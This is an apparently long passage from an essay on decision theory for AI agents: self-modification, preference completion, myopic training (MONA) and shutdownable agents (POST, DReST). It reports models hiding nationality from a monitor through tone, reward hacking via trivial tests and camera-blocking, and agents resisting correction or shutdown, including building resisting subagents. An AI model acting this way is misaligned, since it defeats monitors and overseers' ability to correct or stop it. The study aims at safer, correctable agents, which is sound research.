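| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It makes no difference | Seeks changes that make everything look good |
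| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

For example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. The hedonistic version makes the replacement and no longer needs to win. The realistic version leaves the function alone because it foresees that it would then play worse chess, and it still cares about chess when it makes the decision. It values an action *a* after history *h* at

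Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h′*) + γV(*h′*, π′)]

where *h′* is the history one step later, *u* is its present utility function, and π′ is the policy it will have after the change. V is the value of following π′ from there, still measured by *u*. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

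The theorem lets an agent keep valuing packages across time, because *u* may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose someone offers the database agent a utility function that values each step separately. The agent turns the offer down because it foresees that its later self would refuse to spend resources on copying the records and would never finish the job.

The theorem does not cover agents that value packages across chance, because it assumes expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer that keeps its utility function will rank its options after each observation as it would have wanted beforehand, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The sophisticated agent in the running example is also realistic, in that it foresees its later choice and judges it by its present values. But it foresees that its later self, if unchanged, will take A when it now wants B, so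 it has a reason to change its preferences.

Goal preservation also depends on how well the agent chooses. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by γ, the most it may lose through self-modification, looking ahead from step *t*, is about

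ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have earned. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound starts at 0.01 and reaches the ceiling of 10 by step 67. A distant loss counts for little today, so a slightly careless agent may accept a change that costs its later self a great deal. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function loses at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and the loss doesn't grow.

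These worst cases assume an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects. They show that an agent's values can drift without any pressure toward expected-utility maximization. An agent could lose a package value this way, just as an expected-utility maximizer could lose its utility function.

A developer may not want the agent to defend its values. Everitt and colleagues point out that their realistic agent would resist designers who tried to fix a mistake in its utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that remove this incentive. An agent with such a goal has the same best actions whether or not the goal is guaranteed to survive updates from approved channels. It could therefore protect a package value from everyone else and still give it up when its developer sends a correction.

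### Contracts between the parts of an agent

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences would want to make them complete. Wentworth had earlier defended such agents by modelling them as committees in which every member has a veto. He and Lorell later argued that the members would do better by signing contracts with one another, and that these contracts would give the committee complete preferences.

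In one example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

Suppose John and David have a 40% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 60% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they end up with mushroom 40% of the time and anchovy 60%.

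They could both agree to give up their vetoes. But then they would get anchovy only 40% of the time and pepperoni the other 60%, and David might prefer the original odds. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance to the contract. John gives up the veto on anchovy for certain, and a random draw at the signing gives David a two-thirds chance of losing the veto on pepperoni. Their overall chances are then

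- anchovy: 40% + (⅓ × 60%) = 60%
- pepperoni: ⅔ × 60% = 40%
- mushroom: 0%

The contract turns a 40% chance of mushroom into a 40% chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so both of them gain. If David loses the veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If David keeps it, the pair still won't trade between anchovy and pepperoni but ranks both above mushroom, and a utility function can treat anchovy and pepperoni as tied.

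Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Such an agent can gain from a similar contract if the relevant trades have some chance of coming up. Wentworth grants that if they have no chance, the agent is merely indifferent to completing its preferences. Contracts can improve all preferences except those that some utility function represents.

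That utility function ranks pizzas but doesn't determine how the pair ranks gambles over pizzas, so even if the argument succeeds, it establishes completeness but not independence. The agent in the running example already has complete preferences, so it has nothing to put in such a contract.

### Thornley's dilemma

Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. A pair that knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni can avoid getting stuck with mushroom by following the Caprice Rule, without changing its preferences. A pair that sees only the current offer may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

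Wentworth objected that real agents often plan ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pepperoni offer will follow, and the agent expects to accept it 80% of the time if it comes. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives the agent a 40% chance of pepperoni and a 60% chance of anchovy. If the agent prefers this gamble to mushroom, it makes the swap. If it has no preference, it may swap or keep mushroom, and Thornley considers neither choice a mistake.

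One critic thought that keeping the mushroom pizza was still a mistake, because the gamble never yields anything the agent likes less and may yield something it likes more. Thornley responded that a general rule of preferring options on these grounds leads to cycles. The traveller, for example, has no preference between Austin and Boston, even if one trip improves or worsens slightly. The rule ranks Boston above an even chance of a slightly worse Boston trip or a slightly better Austin trip, and that gamble above Austin. With the cities swapped, the same reasoning ranks Austin above a second gamble, and that gamble above Boston.

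*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 article replying to Wentworth and Lorell, uses theorems to argue that agents with gaps in their preferences need not follow a strategy they consider worse than another available to them.

The contract is a harder case because it improves the pair's overall odds without ever giving them a pizza they prefer to the one they would have had. It replaces either a mushroom pizza with an anchovy one or an anchovy pizza with a pepperoni one, and the pair has no preference in either case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the better odds in such cases. If that is right, a pair that looks ahead should want the odds the contract provides. But they could get the same odds by choosing a policy at the start and keeping to it, just as the sophisticated agent needed a commitment rather than a new utility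 function.

Thornley also concedes that an agent with a gap between two options may not mind if something fills it. An agent usually resists losing a preference because it would then make choices it now dislikes, but an agent with a gap has no such objection to choosing either option. The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson argues that such agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling one can lead to bad choices between other options. Thornley found a short version of this argument unconvincing.

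### A far-sighted designer

The dilemma is about whether an agent would change its own preferences. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a designer who looks ahead, or a training process that plays the same role, might choose the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. The designer would notice the missed pepperoni even if the agent never did. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but points out that it doesn't support the traditional claim that advanced agents will correct themselves.

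The designer's gain also depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted traveller takes Austin with probability *p* and Boston otherwise. In one market, anyone who takes Boston can later exchange it for Austin plus a dollar, so taking Austin at once is a mistake. In another, the cities are reversed. If the two markets are equally likely, the chance of a mistake is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

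whatever *p* is, and giving the traveller a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first market has a probability of 60%, a traveller who always takes Boston makes a mistake only 40% of the time. To do better than that, the designer has to make the traveller look ahead, and a traveller who looks ahead can avoid these mistakes without a fixed preference.

A designer could also remove a package value across chance, even while sharing it. Suppose a myopic agent will face either a direct choice between A and B or the trader's gamble, and can't tell the swap after the 11% event from the direct choice. The designer must give it one preference for both. If the direct choice has probability *d*, an agent that always takes A wins $1 million with probability

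P = *d* + 0.11(1 − *d*)

and one that always takes B wins $5 million with probability 10P/11. With the agent's own dislike of disappointment, the designer prefers the second policy whenever P is below two-thirds, which means whenever *d* is below about 63%. If the trader's gamble is more likely than about 37%, the designer therefore makes the agent prefer B to A, and this removes its violation of independence. The earlier calculation, in which pumps had to be 18 times as common as direct choices, valued each encounter separately. This designer treats the whole deployment as a single gamble.

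Package values can lead to independence in this way, but only if the agent can neither plan ahead nor recognize its situation. If it could do either, the designer could have it keep B after the event and take A in the direct choice.

A designer may also have reasons to build an agent that violates the axioms. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep agents from resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes handling shutdown with a lexicographic utility, an ordered list of utility functions in which each one matters only when those before it are tied. Such an agent would violate continuity, because it would not accept even a slightly higher risk of violating its first priority for any gain in its second.

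### Whether a fixed plan is already a utility function

A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that, under its proposal, the agent still completes its preferences, but does so all at once at the start by settling on a plan, and from then on behaves as if it had no gaps. Another participant in the debate with Thornley similarly argued that, for any agent that keeps to a plan, some utility function would produce the same sequence of actions.

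Any single sequence of behaviour fits some utility function. But we have to know the behaviour before we can write that function down, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

A utility function that ranks outcomes is more informative and sometimes predicts new choices. When the agent in the running example carries out its plan to keep B, it acts as if $5 million were worth 1.15 and nothing were worth −0.06, which makes B worth 1.04. Suppose that after the 11% event someone unexpectedly offers to swap B for a different sure prize. The function predicts that the agent will accept if the prize is worth more than 1.04. This is correct, because an 11% chance of a prize worth 1.04 has a value of r(0.11) × 1.04 = 0.0605, which is also the value of the plan.

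The next day, the agent faces a direct choice between B and a sure prize. The function that accurately described its earlier plan predicts that the agent will keep B unless the prize is worth more than 1.04, but the agent will now take any prize worth more than 0.958. An agent that had really become an expected-utility maximizer would use the same cutoff on both days.

Gaps in preference produce similar evidence. Thornley's traveller may refuse to pay to exchange a chance of a trip to Austin for a chance of a trip to Boston, even when the Boston trip comes with an extra dollar. If the two trips were tied, the traveller would pay a few cents for Boston plus a dollar. Each refusal fits some utility function, but if the traveller refuses trades in both directions at small enough prices, no single function fits all the refusals. Calling the agent an expected-utility maximizer because it has a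 fixed plan therefore adds little unless the same function also fits its choices in other situations.

### Trust between an agent and its successor

Expected-utility maximizers satisfy independence, but they too sometimes want to change their own later choices. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average. After heads, an agent that updates on what it has seen and cares only about money gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore have paid up to $45 for a device that made it pay on heads.

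*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies which agents are free of such conflicts. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same system at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

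Demski and colleagues begin with a version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.1, that chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility before making any observation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. They prove that, under this assumption, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and fairness implies that the two are equally good.

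The theorem is stated for expected utility, but its proof needs only a ranking that treats policies as equally good when they produce the same outward behaviour. The resolute agent's ranking has this property. Keeping B is worth 0.0605 to it whether it holds to its plan or rewrites its preferences, so it gains nothing by rewriting them. An updateless agent with package values across chance would be stable for the same reason.

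Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could feasibly choose its response to every observation in one computation. They want results that hold even if an agent can't predict what its later self or successor will do. Their other candidate, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, which can lead it to a worse payoff than it could get by choosing its actions together. Suppose it must press a green or red button on each of two turns. It knows which turn it is on, but it doesn't remember its first choice. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

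Demski and colleagues' theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that the agent faces no such coordination problems. It also limits each self-modification to a single later response, and requires the agent to estimate how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They regard this last requirement as a weakness of the proof, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The estimate could be harder still for an agent with package values across chance, because the value of a later choice depends on what the other branches contain.

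## Agents that care only about the current step or episode

An agent has a reason to change its preferences only if it cares about the losses they cause. Developers can limit what an agent cares about by training it only on outcomes up to the next step or the end of the current episode. AI safety researchers have proposed such limits to make agents easier to oversee or shut down, and the limits also weaken one pressure toward expected-utility maximization.

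### Losses that fall between episodes

Suppose an AI agent has the same circular preferences as the job candidate. It values each switch at $30, and the dean charges $20, but the agent can see that switching all the way around the circle is worth nothing.

If the agent cares only about the current step, it counts a $10 gain at each switch and never counts the $60 it has paid. An agent that cares about the whole episode counts the loss if all three offers arrive in one episode. But if the dean makes one offer per episode and the contract carries over between episodes, this agent also counts only gains.

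| When the dean's offers arrive | Agent that cares about the current step | Agent that cares about the current episode |
|---|---|---|
| All three in one episode | Three gains of $10 | A loss of $60 |
| One in each of three episodes | Three gains of $10 | Three gains of $10 |

The myopic agent described earlier overlooks its later choices, so it might change its mind if someone explained the trader's scheme. An agent that doesn't care about later steps can understand the scheme and still go along with it. But its owner loses $60 and may retrain or replace it.

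Money pumps that fit inside one episode still affect an agent that cares about the whole episode. In the running example, if the trader's fee, the 11% event and the offer to swap B for a sure $1 million all fall in one episode, a sophisticated agent will still pay up to 0.0023 to lock in B. If the event falls in the next episode, the agent pays nothing, because it doesn't yet care about the event or the prize. It then takes the million in the next episode, so the owner ends up with the plan worth 0.0582 instead of the one worth 0.0605.

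### Training on one step at a time

An agent trained only on immediate reward would be useless for most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way around this. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise all the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts the action to raise only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

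where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

If the database agent were trained on immediate reward alone, it would learn not to copy the records, because copying them has a reward of −1. An overseer who knows that the copies make the later switch worth 10 can add 10 in approval, which brings the total for copying to 9. The agent then copies the records, even though only the overseer values the copying and the switch as a package and the agent's training gives it no reason to care whether the job gets finished.

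An overseer could supply a package value across chance in the same way. If the overseer shares the dislike of disappointment in the running example, its approval of keeping B after the 11% event can be strong enough to outweigh the sure million. To exploit this arrangement, someone would have to influence the overseer's judgment, because the agent doesn't plan over the sequence.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developer wouldn't want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

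In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

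The second setting involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model could without the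 hidden information.

The third setting was a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and get both into the hole. If the intended solution took 10 steps and the trick took 40, the returns would be 0.90 and 1.60. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned the trick, while agents that planned one step ahead and were trained with good approval scores pushed in a single box as intended.

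MONA's protection depends on what the approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the loan overseer's ratings with the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the hidden messages returned. The approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible in advance, because approval based on the real outcome restores the long-range incentives that MONA removes.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent's training gives it an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Training therefore gives it no reason to change what it will prefer at later steps, unless the overseer approves of the change. The proof covers only the incentives created by MONA training, so a model might still have long-range aims from some other part of its training. MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and it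 gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. The agents can plan as far ahead as they like, but they have no preferences about how long they run. The condition, called POST, allows preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

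In Thornley's main example, an agent that values paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of running for one step and making 1 paperclip, and a 10% chance of running for two steps and making 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, but the chance of running for two steps rises to 90%. An expected-utility maximizer resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. It allows shutdown because that yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a one-step run and 3 instead of 2 in a two-step run.

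POST doesn't guarantee this choice by itself. Thornley argues that a competent agent will also refuse to give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If you don't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel gives you, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel. Together with POST, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, which Thornley calls Neutrality. Neutrality applies to nearly all real choices, because a competent agent will assign some probability to every possible length whatever it does.

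Neutrality doesn't settle what to do when one option is better in short runs and the other is better in long ones. With transitivity, a weak form of independence and ordinary expected utility within each length, Thornley derives a stronger rule. The agent picks the option X with the highest value of

*u*₁(X) + *u*₂(X) + *u*₃(X) + …

where *u*₁(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run lasts one step, and so on. An expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term by the chance of that length, but Thornley's agent leaves those chances out. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect how long it runs.

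| Choice | Ordinary expected value | Sum that ignores the chances of each length | Thornley's agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or resist shutdown | 1.2 or 1.8 | 4 or 2 | Allow |
| Take $1 now, or invest for $3 if still running | 1 or 2.97 | 2 or 3 | Invest |
| Earn $1 legally, or steal $2 and probably get shut down before earning $100 | 100 or 3 | 102 or 104 | Steal |

The agent in the last row gives up almost all of its expected earnings for an extra dollar. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. The investment example shows that the agent can still value a plan whose benefit comes later, so POST allows package values across time.

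The argument about resistance has exceptions. If the agent takes surviving after resistance as evidence of its power, it may expect to make 10 paperclips in a long run instead of 2. The sums are then 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting. Thornley expects the agent to devote few resources to resisting in such cases, and so to do little harm, because surviving with almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of its power.

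### A pump that still works

Thornley's agent departs from expected utility in only one respect, but that is enough to violate independence. Thornley gives an example with three gambles, in which a long run lasts one step more than a short one:

- X: an 80% chance of a short run worth 1 and a 20% chance of a long run worth 6
- Y: a 20% chance of a short run worth 1 and an 80% chance of a long run worth 5
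- Z: a long run worth 1

The agent prefers X to Y because they are equal in short runs and X is better in long ones. When a fair coin decides whether it gets its chosen gamble or Z, long runs are worth an average of 2.78 if it chooses Y and 1.83 if it chooses X, so it prefers Y. Mixing both options with the same gamble has reversed its preference.

The agent is in the same position as the agent in the running example. Before the toss it wants Y, but if it escapes Z it will want X. If it can foresee this but can't bind itself, it would pay a trader up to about 0.47 to lock in Y, assuming it gives both run lengths equal weight. The whole sequence fits inside one run, so the agent still incurs the loss even though it is indifferent to run length. Thornley's earlier defence of agents with gaps in their preferences doesn't help, because this agent's preferences are complete among the options it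 will meet.

If the agent responded by changing its preferences to favour Y over X, it would start to pay for longer runs, which POST is meant to prevent. Thornley acknowledges this danger but argues that changing its preferences will usually not be worth it for the agent. In a similar example, the agent considers building a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf after good news. The agent would build the robot if it were free, but not if it cost $1. The break-even price is about 42 cents.

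When a change is cheap enough, Thornley expects the agent to make it openly. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents, and building it openly brings a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. The agent builds it openly because it isn't willing to spend an extra 50 cents to avoid shutdown. People can then notice the attempt and stop it. This is a reasonable defence against a harmful change in preferences, but it relies on the cheapest method being visible, and an agent with easy access to its own training code might not need a visible method.

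### A reward for varying the length of runs

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called DReST to train agents to satisfy POST. The agent goes through a series of runs that it can't tell apart. In run number *i*, its reward is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best score available for the length it chose, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length. Because λ is between 0 and 1, repeating a length lowers the reward.

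Suppose λ is 0.9, each run can be short or long, and the agent always gets the best score for the length it picks. If it chooses the long run twice, it earns 1 + 0.9^½ = 1.949. If it chooses one run of each length, it earns 1 + 0.9^(−½) = 2.054. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't plan to alternate. Its best option is to choose at random each time, which earns 2.001 on average. The advantage of choosing at random grows with the number of runs. Over 64 runs, it earns about 67, while always choosing the same length earns about 19.

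Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes the DReST reward over more than one run chooses evenly among the possible run lengths and gets the best available result for each. Their experiments, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, used simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In the main example, a run lasts four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best reachable coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs.

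The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. On a measure of randomness in the choice of length, where 1 means both lengths are equally likely, the DReST agents scored 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this kind of measure judges performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that stops early and takes the coin worth 2 gets the maximum score, although its user might have preferred the coin worth 3.

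### Experiments with language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In October 2026 they found that the order of the answer options had partly driven their language-model results, and they repeated the work with larger models and random option orders. The corrected account, *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), reports that DReST agents collected 74% of the available coin value on grids they hadn't seen, while agents trained with an ordinary reward collected 67% or 64%, depending on the algorithm. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

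For the language models, each training question described a task and asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. For example, the model might choose between analyses scoring 5 or 3 if it shut down after 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it shut down after 100,000. A model that satisfies POST picks at random between the 5 and the 9. The researchers trained four open-weight models on 2,048 such questions, repeating the training five times for each combination of model and reward. On new tasks, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. With only eight answers per question, a fair coin toss would score about 0.90. The DReST models almost never chose the lower-scoring work for a given shutdown time.

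The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores at each run length for a better chance of a long run. In one question, a model writing a legal summary had a 65% chance of a short run, which would score 3, and a 35% chance of a long run, which would score 9. It could spend time on a script that raised the chance of the long run to 75% but lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality declines it because the score is lower at either length. The table gives the share of answers in which the model accepted the lower scores. In the "small gain" questions, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

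| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the rate in every model, although none of the training questions involved chance. More random answering doesn't explain the whole effect, since it would push the rate toward 50%, and two models fell below 50% on the small-gain questions. The DReST models also still declined to pay in more than 92% of cases where paying would have lowered the expected score as well.

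But in most answers on the main test, the models still paid to change the chances of each run length. They had learned to choose between lengths almost at random, and according to Thornley's argument, a competent agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't do this. Either the models had kept some preference for longer runs, or they don't satisfy the condition about not bribing the ice-cream seller. For now, POST training moves models some way from maximizing expected score but doesn't reliably produce the agent Thornley describes.

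### What could carry over between runs

DReST works only if the agent can't tell the runs in a series apart. If the agent could count them, then over 64 runs with λ at 0.9, it could choose the short length 32 times and then the long length 32 times. It would earn about 16 in the first half and 86 in the second, for a total of 102, compared with 67 for choosing at random. Its choices would involve no randomness, and it would have learned to accept low rewards in some runs to earn more in later ones. Training with memory could therefore teach an agent to care about rewards in later runs, which the boundary between runs was supposed to prevent.

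The language-model experiments avoided this problem. Separate copies of the model gave the 32 answers to each question at the same time, and the reward was averaged over every possible order of the answers. But if a developer trains agents to leave notes for their next session and rewards them when the notes prove useful, this connects the sessions again.

A developer can also connect episodes by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied learners that received only immediate rewards. The learners were part of population-based training, an outer process that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. They found that this process could produce learners that gave up immediate reward for a later benefit.

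Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 in the current episode, or take nothing and start the next episode with a bonus of 2. Updates based on each episode's reward favour taking the 1. Over 100 episodes, however, an agent that always takes the 1 earns 100, while one that always waits earns 198. A developer who keeps the agent with the higher total will keep the one that waits, even though each reward covered only one episode. Companies that choose between versions of a model by their results over several months are selecting in a similar way.

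An agent could also get around the boundary by creating subagents. An agent that satisfies POST would create a subagent that resists shutdown if doing so looked worthwhile at every possible run length. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to create subagents is to copy itself, and the copies would share its indifference to run length.

Longer runs can give an agent that cares only about the current run a reason to avoid losses, even if nothing carries over between runs. If the dean makes one offer a day and each run lasts a day, the agent never counts a loss. If each run lasts three days, the same agent with the same preferences loses $60 within a run and has a reason to avoid the loss. The language-model experiments provide little evidence about the effect of run length, because their questions described runs of 50,000 steps or more but the models only had to write a short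 answer about a hypothetical run.

Developers could keep runs short by restarting their agents often, but this can prevent the agents from finishing longer jobs. If the database agent has to copy the records in one run and switch the software over in the next, it has no reason to pay for the copies, so the company never gets the finished job. An overseer's approval can give the agent that reason if the overseer understands the whole plan. Otherwise, the developer's simplest remedy is to make the run long enough to cover the job, but then more of the agent's losses also fall within the run.

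## What it takes for an AI agent to keep to a plan

A longer run also gives an agent more chances to lose track of its plan. In the running example, the resolute agent refuses to pay the trader's fee. If the 11% event then occurs and the trader offers A, the sure $1 million, the agent keeps B, the gamble on $5 million. A working system has to do five things to follow this plan.

| Task | Cost | How it fails | How the failure shows |
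|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the plan | About 20 backward passes instead of one | The search stops at a worse plan | The agent pays the fee or plans to swap |
| Store the plan | A few numbers in memory | A restart or a shortened history loses them | The agent takes A and can't state its plan |
| Recognize the step | A record of whether the 11% event has occurred | The agent confuses the swap with a direct choice | It keeps B in a direct choice, or takes A after the event |
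| Refuse the swap | 0.042, by its values at that moment | The offer outweighs the plan | It states the plan correctly and takes A anyway |
| Separate news from temptation | Checking each new fact | It reopens the plan for everything or for nothing | A $1 bonus changes its choice, or a $2 million bonus doesn't |

An agent can lose a lot if it is mistaken about which step of its plan it has reached. If the database agent forgets that it has copied the records, it loses 1 by copying them again. If it wrongly believes it has copied them, it switches the software over and ends up with −5.

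An agent that has lost its plan and an agent that can't resist the offer both take A. A developer can distinguish them by asking the agent to state its plan just before it chooses. An agent can sometimes recover a lost plan. Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that an agent that never made a resolution can still consider what it would have resolved earlier. The agent in the example could do this only if it still knew that an 11% event had led to the choice.

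### When to reopen a plan

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why agents with limited time need plans. In his example, a traveller who plans to meet a friend on Sunday afternoon and fly home that evening still has to choose a way to the airport, but can ignore the afternoon limousine because it conflicts with the meeting. The plan saves effort only if the traveller doesn't keep reconsidering it. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection. Suppose the database agent learns, halfway through copying, of a tool that would save $20. If working out a new plan would cost $50, the agent should carry on with the old one.

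People rarely do this calculation. They rely on habits, such as whether to reconsider when theatre tickets cost more than expected. Bratman judges a habit by its long-run results, which include other people's willingness to make plans with someone reliable. But if changing course would obviously be better, even allowing for the trouble of reconsidering, Bratman thinks a reasonable person must reconsider. Following the habit anyway would resemble what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship".

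Bratman and McClennen disagree about a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill, but the money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink it. McClennen's resolute agent can form the intention and win the money because it will drink the toxin. Bratman thinks that, by the afternoon, drinking it would be silly.

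But Bratman makes an exception for machines. A person who wants reasons for each act, as well as for each rule, will struggle to follow a rule when breaking it is clearly better. The designer of an AI planner only has to decide which rule works best in the long run and build it in. Bratman allows that the best rule might be McClennen's. The exception fits a conventional program better than a language model, which may reason about each act in words and find the argument for breaking the rule.

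An AI agent could keep to a plan by forming what Richard Holton calls a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he defines this as an intention meant to withstand desires the agent expects to have. A resolution gives the agent a reason not to reconsider when those desires prompt it to. Once the agent has started to reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many. In his lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, Holton writes that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that you should revise, and then not revise, but it can be rational never to reconsider. He also recognizes that sticking to a resolution can be stubborn. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should give up if the thirst becomes enormous.

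On this view, the agent in the example should not compare A with B again, because it would find A better by 0.042. Without that comparison, it also wouldn't be keeping B while preferring A, which Gustafsson considers irrational. A program can do this by checking the stored plan first and running the comparison only when something happens that the plan didn't cover.

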